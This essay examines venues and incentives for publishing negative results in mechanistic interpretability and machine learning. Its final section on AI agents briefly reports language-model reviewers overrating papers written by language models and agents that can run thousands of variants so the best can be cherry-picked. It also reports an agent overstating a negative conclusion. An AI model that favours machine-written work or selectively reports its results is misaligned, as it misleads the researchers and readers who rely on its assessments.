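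Forum readers sometimes review work after it is published. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a comment on the forum LessWrong about the GPT-2 circuit for names. The commenter retested the circuit with causal scrubbing, a stricter method that replaces any activation the explanation treats as irrelevant. The circuit recovered only a fraction of the model's original preference for the right name, less than the published faithfulness score suggested. The commenter was unsure how to interpret the numbers. The retest is useful to anyone who relies on the circuit, but someone who reads only the published paper would have no reason to look for it.

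Researchers cite posts. BlackboxNLP (2026) lists seven works in the description of its Reproducibility Challenge, including two LessWrong posts and three preprints. But a post has no guaranteed final version, and Lan and colleagues point out that forum posts and social-media threads can disappear.

### Workshops

A workshop is a short meeting attached to a conference, with its own call for papers and reviewers. Some workshops are archival, meaning they publish accepted papers in permanent proceedings. Authors can later submit a paper from a non-archival workshop to a conference, but until then readers have no formal publication to cite.

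| Workshop | Length | Review | Permanent record | What a negative paper needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop | 4 pages, or 8 (9 in 2025) | Double-blind in 2024 | Non-archival in 2024 and 2026 | Rigour and, in 2025, frankness about limitations |
| Insights from Negative Results in NLP | 4 pages | Its own reviewers, or reviews from a shared service | ACL Anthology | Important implications for other researchers |
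| I Can't Believe It's Not Better | 4 pages, or 2 for "tiny" papers | Double-blind in 2025 | Hosted on the website OpenReview in 2025 | For a tiny paper in 2025, a problem and a negative outcome |
| BlackboxNLP special track | 6 pages | Double-blind | ACL Anthology | A reproduction of an established result, preferably with random baselines and effect sizes |

The ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) accepted 93 papers. Its organisers invited "rigorous negative results", software, datasets and tutorials as less standard contributions to the field. They also asked authors to look for cases where interpretability beats strong baselines in a fair comparison. However, reviewers had to judge originality and novelty as well as technical strength and relevance, and the first two criteria would count against a straightforward replication.

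Critical work could still do well there. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* won third prize and later appeared at the main NeurIPS conference. Honourable mentions went to a paper on the problems of using counterfactuals to interpret networks and to one on measuring progress in SAEs with models trained on board games.

The organisers were more specific about honesty when the workshop moved to NeurIPS the following year. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Reminder* (2025), they welcomed replications and critiques, and said they would consider inconclusive work that clearly documented its strengths and weaknesses. They would reject papers that played down or left out significant limitations. That rule has much the same purpose as full-suite reporting, but reviewers cannot enforce it for limitations they cannot detect, such as those revealed by a task that the author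 ran and never mentioned.

That edition drew more than 600 people, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. The announcement of the next one, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026), doesn't mention negative results and leaves details of its scope to the full call. In 2024 the organisers turned away work already accepted elsewhere, but they opened the 2026 workshop to work at any stage, including papers that ICML had already accepted. A negative result can therefore be formally published and also presented to a specialist audience.

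The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP (2026) has the most detailed list of the submissions it wants. Several entries match problems in interpretability, such as trivial baselines that work suspiciously well and results that change with the random initialisation. For papers on failed techniques, the organisers prefer techniques that many practitioners would think reasonable to try, and they want an explanation or hypothesis for the failure.

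If another venue rejected a paper, its authors can attach the old reviews and their response. The new reviewers don't see these, but the organisers can take the earlier revisions into account. In 2026 the organisers also planned to ask authors with accepted papers to nominate the work that reported the original positive result, so that both groups could discuss the failure together.

The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP (2025) received 25 papers and accepted 16 (64%). BlackboxNLP (2025) accepted 57 of 99 submissions (58%), although 26 of those were two-page abstracts, so the rates are not strictly comparable. The Insights workshop does not seem especially hard to get into, but few researchers submit to it. Its six volumes from 2020 to 2025 each contain 14 to 25 papers, with no upward trend.

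At least two of the 16 papers at the 2025 Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP were on interpretability, and none was on SAEs. Mondal and colleagues located neurons specific to one language and fine-tuned only those neurons to try to improve the models' performance in languages with little training data. Performance did not improve on either of two benchmarks. Koulogeorge and colleagues showed that models that explain a decision by pointing to similar examples give explanations that do not accurately reflect their reasoning. They identified two places in the design where the mismatch can arise and proposed a remedy.

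I Can't Believe It's Not Better (ICBINB) covers machine learning more broadly. In its 2020 call, ICBINB preferred authors to explain a failure but did not require an explanation if they could show why the result was of interest. It also required them to criticise their own method. ICBINB (2025) accepted tiny papers that did little more than describe a problem in an application of deep learning and the negative outcome. Its theme changes, and ICBINB (2026) asked for evidence of the limitations of large language models, so an interpretability paper would have had to fit that subject. Reviewers could nominate papers for an award for the most surprising negative result, according to ICBINB's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2026).

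BlackboxNLP, which ran the 2025 competition on circuits, created the outlet closest to the needs of interpretability researchers. Its *Call for Papers* (2026) announced a special track for reproducing established interpretability results, because the organisers considered such incremental work valuable but hard to publish. Authors have to add something to the reproduction, such as a statistical test of the effect's size or an experiment on a previously untested model.

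The related Reproducibility Challenge has four themes: baselines, ablations (removing parts of a method to see which ones matter), generalisation and evaluation. Entrants who choose the baselines theme can tune an old paper's baselines properly or add newer ones. Kantamneni and colleagues did this kind of work when they built their better baseline for whole texts.

BlackboxNLP encourages negative results on all four themes. It treats them as evidence of where a claim stops holding, and describes their purpose as enriching earlier work rather than questioning its validity. This framing may make the original authors more willing to help, but it fits poorly when a reproduction shows that the original claim was wrong.

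### Main conferences

Negative findings can be published without a special track. Besides the probing study, a critical SAE paper by Heap et al. (2026), *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, appeared at ICLR. Heap et al. found that high average interpretability scores do not guarantee that an SAE has identified features the model learned, and they recommended routinely comparing against randomised baselines. An earlier version had been available as a preprint since January 2025, more than a year before the conference.

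Papers that explain why a method failed are more useful than those that only report that it lost a comparison, because readers can predict where else it will fail. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, presented at NeurIPS in 2024, explains why SAEs give misleading results when used to break steering vectors down into latents. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Steering vectors do not resemble the activations that SAEs learn from. They can also point meaningfully in the opposite direction to a latent, whereas a standard SAE can only add latents in positive amounts.

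In 2026, NeurIPS began asking main-track authors to choose one of five contribution types: General, Theory, Use-Inspired, Concept & Feasibility, or Negative Results (NeurIPS, 2026). Reviewers use the same form for every type but interpret the criteria differently for each. Nobody can change the type after submission.

The reviewing guidelines from NeurIPS (2026) require more than a failed experiment for the Negative Results type. Authors have to support the result with deeper analysis, using either proofs or careful experiments guided by ideas about the cause. The result has to be surprising, meaning that it contradicts a popular belief, and it has to change how researchers approach an important question. Authors do not have to offer a solution.

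The guidelines illustrate the last requirement with the fact that a linear classifier cannot separate two classes whose boundary is curved. This fact matters a great deal, and an author could prove it rigorously and explain it clearly, but it would still fail the requirement because readers already know it or would not be surprised by it.

NeurIPS gives two older papers as models. One proves that several reasonable definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once. The other uses experiments and theory to show that the standard explanation of why classical models work on new data cannot account for neural networks. Neither reports a new method losing to a baseline. NeurIPS also mentions a third paper, on AI in healthcare, which has negative findings but belongs in the separate Evaluations & Datasets Track because its main focus is evaluation. By the same reasoning, an audit of SAE benchmarks,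 such as Chanin's, would probably belong there.

In the same year, NeurIPS made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) an official track. Joelle Pineau had started it in 2018 as a community experiment in which researchers picked a published paper and tried to reproduce it. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026), authors must first get their paper accepted by *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that reviews submissions all year. A committee then does a light check that the paper suits the track, and if it does, the authors present it at the conference. A paper that the committee turns down still has a permanent, citable publication in TMLR.

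The MLRC organisers value a failure to reproduce a result as much as a confirmation, if the authors document what they tried and found. They do not require the failure to be surprising. They have found that the most insightful submissions also test a claim in new settings.

The route is slow. TMLR had to accept a paper by 30 September 2026 for it to appear at the conference in December. The organisers suggested submitting well before then, with an expression of interest by 4 June. By comparison, the 2024 mechanistic interpretability workshop took place 59 days after its submission deadline, and a laboratory can publish a post as soon as it is written.

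### How a plain negative result would fare

Suppose a researcher completes the hypothetical 80-task study planned earlier and finds that SAE probes have no useful advantage over linear probes. The researcher followed the plan and reported every task, but cannot explain the result. The table gives each outlet's likely decision under its published criteria.

| Outlet | Likely verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
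| Forum post or research blog | Accepted | Nobody reviews it first |
| ICBINB | Perhaps | Tiny papers have light requirements, but the theme has to fit |
| Insights workshop | Probably, after one addition | Many people would think SAE probes worth trying, but the paper needs a hypothesis about the failure |
| BlackboxNLP special track | Only as a reproduction | The study has to retest an established result |
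| TMLR and the MLRC track | Only as a reproduction | The study has to test specific claims from published work |
| NeurIPS, General type | Possible | Reviewers can value an evaluation of existing methods |
| NeurIPS, Negative Results type | Rejected | No deeper analysis and, by 2026, little surprise |

The last two rows suggest that an author with a negative result should not automatically choose the type named after it. Under the NeurIPS guidelines for General papers, new insights from evaluating existing methods are as valuable as a new method, and the results need not be surprising. The plain study would still have to teach reviewers something, but it would have a better chance as a General paper. Authors cannot switch types if they pick the wrong one.

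The study by Kantamneni and colleagues would probably have met the stricter criteria in early 2025, because many researchers still expected SAEs to outperform other methods and the study tested specific ideas about when they should. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether the DeepMind team's study of harmful intent is deep enough to meet them, because it covered one task and left several possible explanations open.

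Surprise is a questionable criterion because it depends on timing. The first report that SAE probes lose to simple baselines contradicts a popular belief, but a fourth is no longer surprising, even though researchers need it to learn how widely the failure holds. Reviewers also can't judge surprise before they see the result, so the criterion wouldn't work for registered reports.

Surprising negative results are also more likely to be wrong. Suppose a study detects a real advantage 80% of the time and reports a false one 5% of the time. If experts are right to give a method a 90% chance of working, then after one negative study the chance that it works is still

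(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 65%

If the method had started with an even chance of working, the same negative study would lower that chance to 17%. NeurIPS is therefore right to want deeper analysis of a result that contradicts what most people believe. But the Negative Results type excludes plain, unsurprising results, which readers can more safely accept without such analysis.

The 80-task study could have a better chance of publication if it were built around an existing claim, such as Anthropic's report of a slight advantage for SAE probes. If it first reproduced that comparison and then extended it to 80 tasks, it would suit BlackboxNLP's special track, or TMLR if the claim counts as published work. When a new method fails on its first trial, there is no published claim to re-examine, so this is the hardest kind of negative result to publish in any peer-reviewed venue.

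### Reviewing that never closes

Lan and colleagues propose a website for findings that do not fit into papers, including negative results, replications, criticisms and half-finished experiments. They call these findings "meta-results". Anyone could comment on or revise the work at any time, which they call continuous reviewing. They published the proposal at ACL 2026, a main conference in NLP.

Two peer-reviewed papers gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their results could not be compared because their methods differed. Reviewers had approved each paper separately, and nobody was responsible for comparing them.

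Findings also get lost when researchers share them only in conversation. When Heap et al.'s work was still a preprint, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks wrote in a discussion of it on the social network X that "this experiment has been done at least 3 times". If Marks meant the comparison with random networks, several groups had already made it, and many readers of the preprint evidently did not know.

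On the proposed site, researchers would upload a study's hypothesis, results and code to a repository. For the 80-task study, other users might then add a third model or find a fault in the tuning of the baseline. The site would credit each contribution, much as GitHub does for software. A claim such as "SAE probes beat linear probes when data are scarce" could have its own page, with evidence from every relevant paper and repository.

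Users could also record what each claim depends on, down to a single plot in a paper. If someone disproved one of these assumptions, the site would lower the claim's score and alert the claim's followers. Lan and colleagues suggest that AI agents could trace long chains of claims and rerun code, while people check their output. The scores could be calculated using probabilistic soft logic, a system that connects evidence to conclusions through weighted rules.

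Over time, users would turn lessons from these discussions into guidelines. One user might propose that every circuit study include a particular test, and others would argue for or against it with evidence from the repositories. Lan and colleagues want the guidelines to be minimal and open to revision, and they warn against treating a completed checklist as proof that a study is sound.

They illustrate such an audit with an invented study of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The auditors confirm the data, the interventions and the main plots, but notice that the study measures success only by the probability of the label "urgent". When they instead measure how far the model's score for "urgent" exceeds its score for "not urgent", several supposedly important components have little effect or the opposite effect. The central claim fails, and the auditors ask for a new study with pre-registered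 metrics. An ordinary reviewer could have questioned the metric but would rarely have had time to rerun the experiments.

The proposal's most obvious weakness, which Lan and colleagues acknowledge, is that the site has no users yet. It would be useful only if many people contributed, and few have a reason to join before others do. Lan and colleagues hope public portfolios of reviews and replications will attract contributors, as reputations do on the programming site Stack Overflow. They intend to test interest through surveys and workshops.

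The site would not solve selective reporting either, since users would choose what to upload. A page with twelve successes and three failures might reflect how often a method works, or only which experiments people chose to post. Asking users to register experiments on the site before running them would help, because readers could then see how many registered experiments have no report.

The scores have a similar problem. Ten repositories that use the same SAE and datasets do not provide ten independent pieces of evidence, and a score calculated as if they did would greatly overstate the strength of the evidence. Lan and colleagues describe the scores as suggestions that people should check, but readers in a hurry may well rely on them without checking.

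Filtering contributions would also be difficult. Lan and colleagues would let users show only posts by verified experts, chosen by reputation and references the way conferences choose reviewers, but the two contradictory papers had already passed that kind of review. Another option is to have a language model judge whether an argument is logically justified before its author's vote counts fully. The model might rate fluent writing above correct results, so the site would first have to test it on disputes researchers have already settled.

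The full design includes several versions of each map of claims, with different rules about who can contribute and which votes count. That is a lot to build for a site without users. A smaller trial could start with one disputed claim and the people who have published evidence on it, to test whether they keep the page up to date.

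## Why the norms are hard to adopt

An author who reports every task or publishes a failure bears most of the burden, while other researchers get most of the benefit. Reviewers could offset some of this burden by rewarding openness, but they seem more inclined to reward new methods that outperform existing ones.

### What reviewers reward

Many researchers admit to favouring positive results when they report their work. In *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks*, Parra Escartín, Lynn and colleagues (2021) surveyed researchers about competitions in which several teams build systems for the same task. Asked whether they tended to report positive rather than negative results, 70% leaned towards "always" on a four-point scale from "never" to "always". The team advertised the survey on mailing lists and social media between April and June 2017 and analysed 167 responses, 138 of them from people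 who had taken part in such a competition.

The respondents chose to take part, and the middle points of the scale had no labels, so the 70% probably includes people with only a slight tendency. A couple of respondents said negative results can hurt a paper's chances of publication.

Researchers also share null results less often than their opinions would suggest. In *The state of null results*, a survey of 11,069 researchers, 85% said sharing null results was important. Of the 7,057 who had obtained null results, 68% had shared them in some form, but only 30% had submitted them to a journal. Their worries included damage to their reputation and a low chance of acceptance.

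Surveys of authors can't show whether the authors are right to expect rejection. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) points out that authors' reluctance and journals' selection both keep negative results from being published, and that their effects are hard to separate. An experiment can isolate the effect of journals' selection by showing people the same study with different results.

For *The Null Result Penalty* (2022), Chopra, Haaland and colleagues gave each of 480 economists four short descriptions of studies, with the main result chosen at random. In one, a grant for poorer students raised the share who completed a degree by either 6.6 or 1.1 percentage points, with the same standard error (2.9 points) in both versions. The economists put the chance of publication 14.1 percentage points lower when the effect was close to zero, and rated the study's quality lower. Journal editors and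 doctoral students penalized these studies to a similar degree.

Some of the penalty for null results seems to be a mistake. In a second experiment, doctoral students and early-career researchers judged the null results to be much less precise, although the stated precision was identical. The penalty in the main experiment also grew by 6.3 points when experts had predicted a large effect. Null results were therefore penalized more when they were surprising, whereas NeurIPS requires surprise for its Negative Results type. Only 3.4% of the invited economists took part, and they predicted what journals would do instead of making real decisions.

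Evidence on machine-learning reviewers is less direct. *Prior and Prejudice* (2020) describes a randomised experiment that found some bias among novice reviewers against papers that another conference had rejected. If papers with negative results are more likely to be rejected when first submitted, this bias would also hurt them when they are resubmitted.

In *LazyReview*, Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025) labelled 500 passages from the weaknesses sections of NLP paper reviews for "lazy thinking", which means dismissing a paper with a rule of thumb. The most common kind was a demand for more experiments without a proper reason, followed by complaints about novelty. The study did not compare reviews of positive and negative results, but both complaints are easy to make about a paper that reports a failure to improve on an existing method.

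Some researchers don't try to publish a correction. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, describe a new training algorithm that seemed to beat the standard one because its creators had tuned the standard one badly. The researcher who discovered the poor tuning said the field would not value a paper about it, and never documented it outside Twitter.

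### The burden of proof on a failure

One success is enough to show that a method can work, but a method that fails in every setting tested may still work in another. An author who reports a failure therefore has to explain why trying other models, layers or hyperparameters would not have changed the result. The failure may also come from a bug in the author's implementation, since bugs usually make a method look worse.

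Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) reply in *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* that positive results have the same weakness, because a small improvement may depend on one lucky setting or on hand-picked datasets. They conclude that reviewers should examine the experiment equally carefully in both cases. This is right, but the likely errors differ. Reviewers should check positive results for selection and a weak baseline, and negative results for bugs and too little tuning of the new method.

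Authors can answer part of the objection with a positive control, a test on which the method is already known to succeed. If their code reproduces a published success before it produces the failure, a bug is a less likely explanation. They can also limit the claim, since "SAE probes did not help on these 80 tasks" is much easier to defend than "SAE probes do not help".

### Time, compute and loyalty

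Kantamneni and colleagues tried 5,650 combinations of dataset, baseline and hyperparameter setting for the standard conditions alone. Probes are quick to fit, but SAEs take much longer to train. Korznikov and colleagues needed 12 hours for each SAE, and at that rate, training four designs with three random seeds each would occupy one graphics card for six days. Many people enter interpretability through fellowships that last only a few months, and a conference deadline may fall before the fellowship ends. Someone with a promising result and two weeks left will probably write it up before tuning the baseline.

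Authors also have little reason to test against a strong baseline, because it can make a promising result disappear. McGreivy and Hakim's *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) reviews research that uses machine learning to solve equations from fluid physics. According to a summary in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), 93% of the 82 articles claimed to beat traditional methods, and 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines.

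Full-suite reporting favours laboratories with more hardware. In the survey by Parra Escartín and colleagues, 81% agreed that well-resourced groups have an unfair advantage in shared tasks. Requiring every author to run every task would increase that advantage unless somebody paid for the extra runs.

Researchers also become attached to the methods they have spent years on. Google DeepMind's team and Kantamneni and colleagues published negative findings despite their hopes for SAEs, but no one knows how many other teams shelved theirs. Attachment affects reviewing too. Schaeffer and colleagues say that critical papers sometimes go to reviewers with ties to the work under criticism, though more often the reviewers are indifferent to that work.

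### Two authors with the same method

A simple example with invented numbers shows how these incentives combine. Two authors have independently tested the same method on the same 20 tasks, and it beat the baseline on four. Each author can report all 20 results or only the four wins, and reviewers can't see how many tasks an author ran. The two papers compete for limited places, so their chances of acceptance always add up to 60%.

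| | Second author reports 4 tasks | Second author reports 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **First author reports 4 tasks** | 30% each | First 45%, second 15% |
| **First author reports 20 tasks** | First 15%, second 45% | 30% each |

Full reporting lowers an author's chance of publication by 15 percentage points whatever the other author does. The chance falls from 30% to 15% if the other author reports four tasks, and from 45% to 30% if the other reports all 20. The 15-point gap is close to the penalty Chopra and colleagues measured, but the other figures are arbitrary.

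If both authors reported everything, each would have the same 30% chance as when both report selectively. Readers would also learn that the method did not win on 16 tasks, but neither author can bring about this outcome alone.

Acceptance is partly a matter of chance. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which two independent committees reviewed 10% of the submissions to NeurIPS 2021. The committees disagreed on 23% of those papers, and about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the conference had repeated the process.

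Reviewers could remove the advantage of selective reporting by treating every missing result as a loss. On a suite of 20 tasks, a paper that reported only its four wins would then look no better than one that reported all 20 results. This requires a standard suite, because otherwise reviewers can't tell that anything is missing. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) recommends that reviewers ask themselves, "Might I have accepted this paper if the authors had done a worse job?" In the model the answer is often yes, since leaving out 16 results raises the chance of acceptance.

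Now suppose the venue requires the full table. Both authors report all 20 tasks and each has a 30% chance of acceptance, so the rule puts neither at a disadvantage. But reviewers still see the results before they decide. If the second author had a better method that won on 14 tasks, the first author's chance might be 15% and the second's 45%, and the first might not submit. Requiring full tables prevents authors from hiding losses within a paper, but a paper with poor results can still go unpublished.

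If a venue accepts plans before there are results, two equally good plans each have a 30% chance of acceptance, no matter how many tasks their methods later win. After acceptance, an author would gain nothing by hiding losses, and doing so would break the agreement. The author with the better method loses that advantage, which some people would consider a drawback.

### Changing how venues decide

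Registered reports address the incentive most directly, but they have been rare in AI. When more than 250 journals across all fields offered them, the AI researcher Gundersen reported in *AI Magazine* that none of the 20 top-ranked AI journals did. He gives two practical reasons. Another group may publish the same idea first during the extra round of review, and most conferences have a single deadline. A conference with several review rounds could accept a plan in one round and the results in a later one, but some authors would not finish in time, as apparently happened with the NeurIPS workshops.

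A journal that takes submissions all year, such as TMLR, would avoid the deadline problem. According to *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021), rising computing costs should also make authors more interested in the early feedback that registered reports offer.

Karl and colleagues propose a faster version in which nobody has to wait for approval before starting work. Authors run the study as usual and first submit the paper without its results. Reviewers make an initial decision on the idea and the experimental design, then see the results before making the final one. Hiding the results reduces the reviewers' bias but does little about the authors' bias. The authors already know the results when they describe the design, so they could describe a study of only the four tasks they won.

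*Results Blind Reviewing* (2023) argues that appeals to reviewers will not be enough and that the process itself has to change. Experience with reviewer guidelines supports this. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the main NLP conferences, added warnings against lazy thinking to its guidelines in 2021, but such thinking still made up 24.3% of the problems that authors reported with their reviews at ACL 2023. More specific help may work better. When Purkayastha and colleagues had people rewrite reviews, readers found the rewrites more comprehensive and easier to act on if the rewriters had been shown the lazy passages.

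Required result tables would be easier to introduce than registered reports. To be fair to small groups, a conference could let authors mark a cell "not run" if they gave a reason. A reader would then know that 16 results were missing, which is most of what the selective author in the model wants to hide. Authors could still try several suites and report only the best one, so the rule should also require them to list every suite they tried.

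Funders can set conditions before a project starts, when authors have no results to protect. They could hold back part of a grant until every planned result is public, and set aside money for baselines. Someone would have to enforce these conditions, as with trial registration in medicine. Funders also have little influence over companies that pay for their own research.

Another remedy is to give credit for replication. Karl and colleagues observe that a researcher who carefully reimplements and compares existing methods would have had a much better chance of publication by proposing a new one. They want publication and funding specifically for replications. They also suggest that competition winners describe what they tried without success, as the organisers of a 2022 wildlife identification contest encouraged. The winners can be frank because their papers are already guaranteed publication,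 and registered reports work for the same reason.

### A track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues want the main machine-learning conferences to create a track for refutations and critiques. Reviewers would judge whether a criticism is correct, substantive, constructive and important. The criticised authors could respond, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper. The track would accept criticism of a misleading conclusion even when the original numbers are reproducible.

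They argue for a separate track partly because critiques get little attention elsewhere. *Distill*, a respected but less prominent journal, published a critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to fool a network. The critique had 2% as many citations as the original paper. They compare their proposal to the datasets and benchmarks track, which NeurIPS created because authors had too little incentive to work on either.

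Critics fear that a track for refutations would attract petty or hostile submissions, and refutations can also be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a team that claimed to have broken a defence against adversarial examples, then found errors in its own experiments and had to revise the claim. They propose strict standards and possibly several rounds of exchange with the original authors.

The track would be most useful for results showing that existing methods work less well than people thought. It would not help researchers publish failed first trials of new methods, which are already the hardest negative results to publish. It would also favour critiques of influential papers, since importance is one of the criteria. That is a sensible use of reviewers' time, but many of the claims that a fellowship student might build on come from papers that few people have read. NeurIPS's 2026 track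 for reproductions and its Negative Results type now serve part of the same purpose.

### The case against compulsory rules

Compulsory pre-registration would suit exploratory work badly, and interpretability is a young field with a lot of it. For example, a student who had to register a plan before examining each SAE latent would examine fewer of them. Gundersen supports registered reports but sees no value in them for exploratory research. Karl and colleagues think pre-registration has not caught on in machine learning partly because researchers need to change direction quickly.

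Compulsory suites could also keep bad metrics in use. If a conference had required all eight SAEBench metrics in 2025, authors would have spent effort on two that Chanin later advised against. Some authors would probably have adjusted their methods to score well on those two. In the shared-task survey, 66% of respondents said they tended to tune their systems to the competition's metric instead of the real application.

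Authors may also meet the formal requirements without following the practices behind them. Some psychologists earned badges for pre-registration while departing from their plans, and machine-learning conferences rarely check the reproducibility checklists that authors fill in. Unenforced rules take up time and may lead readers to trust a paper more than they should.

These are good objections to a rule for every paper, but they are weaker against a rule for papers that claim a new method beats an old one, because such a claim already requires a comparison, which the authors have already run. A conference could require those papers to list every task and baseline tried, and require exploratory papers only to be labeled as such. It could also review the list of suites each year and drop metrics that fail an audit.

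### What AI agents change

AI agents can now do much of the work that makes full reporting difficult. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days and $3,000 in model credits. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and robustness checks and fixed almost every technical problem themselves. With this help, an author would find it harder to justify leaving most of a suite untested for lack of time, though the experiments would still need computing power.

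The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer, David Africa, wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". Another, Viet Nguyen, objected that an agent had concluded that no signal from inside a model could help, after finding only that the few it tested did not. Nguyen was right to object to this, which is the usual weakness of a negative result.

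Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents started with more marketable claims, dropped them when the evidence went against them, and supplied code to reproduce every result. But honest reporting did not make up for small, hand-picked datasets and a poor choice of experiments. The study covers only two research questions, and newer models may make better choices.

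Agents also make selection much easier. The best of 20 useless variants scores on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000, which an agent could run without supervision, scores 3.24 above it. With the noise Chanin measured on Targeted Probe Perturbation, the best of 1,000 variants with a true score of 0.094 would score about 0.162.

The same thing can happen with whole papers. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers for blind review and announce only the acceptances. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, 20 submissions would produce at least one acceptance 88% of the time.

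Agents can help catch such problems by checking papers against their code. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues applied a system called AuditOwl to 100 randomly chosen experimental papers from the conference's main track.

| Result of the audit | Number |
|---|---|
| Papers with code that the system could retrieve | 87 of 100 |
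| Discrepancies found | 609 (median of 7 per paper) |
| Discrepancies of high or medium severity | 388 |
| Papers with code found for every result traced | 8% |
| Checked findings that researchers judged incorrect | 1.7% of 120 |
| Checked findings judged incorrect or trivial | 10% of 120 |

Most of the discrepancies were missing code or differences between what the paper described and what the code did. Missing code prevents anyone from checking a result, but it doesn't mean the result is false. The low error rate means that the system seldom raises a false alarm, but it doesn't measure how many problems the system overlooks. On a different test, with 92 real discrepancies between papers and code, the best system found 46.7%, according to the slides *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*.

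An audit could change authors' behaviour if it caught selective reporting often enough. In the two-author model, suppose it catches a selective author with probability q and the venue then rejects the paper. Ignoring any places this frees for the other author, an author with a selective rival has a 30% × (1 − q) chance of acceptance by reporting selectively and a 15% chance by reporting everything. Full reporting is then better if q is above one half. If the rival reports everything, q only has to be above one third. An audit of the submitted code may well fall short of both thresholds, because an author can delete the 16 lost tasks from the repository before submitting it.

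Repositories made by agents are often hard to audit. *Beyond the Text* (2026) examined 188 of them and set aside 92 for lack of evidence. In 79 of those 92, the dataset or the trained model was unavailable.

AI reviewers could bring back the bias that these checks are meant to reduce. In simulations reported in *LLM-REVal* (2025), language model reviewers overrated papers written by language models and undervalued critical work by people. The AAAI conference has already added an AI review for 22,977 submissions. A venue that does the same should test its system on pairs of papers that differ only in whether the result is positive.

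A log of every attempt would reveal the unreported attempts that code audits miss. People forget what they tried, but software can record an agent's runs automatically. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an auditing system that numbers each run, saves its command and raw output, and keeps earlier runs when it adds new ones. If research agents kept similar records, readers could see whether the reported variant was one of three or one of a thousand. Authors could still delete the log or run other agents without one, so the record would be more convincing if the company that provides the computing power kept it.
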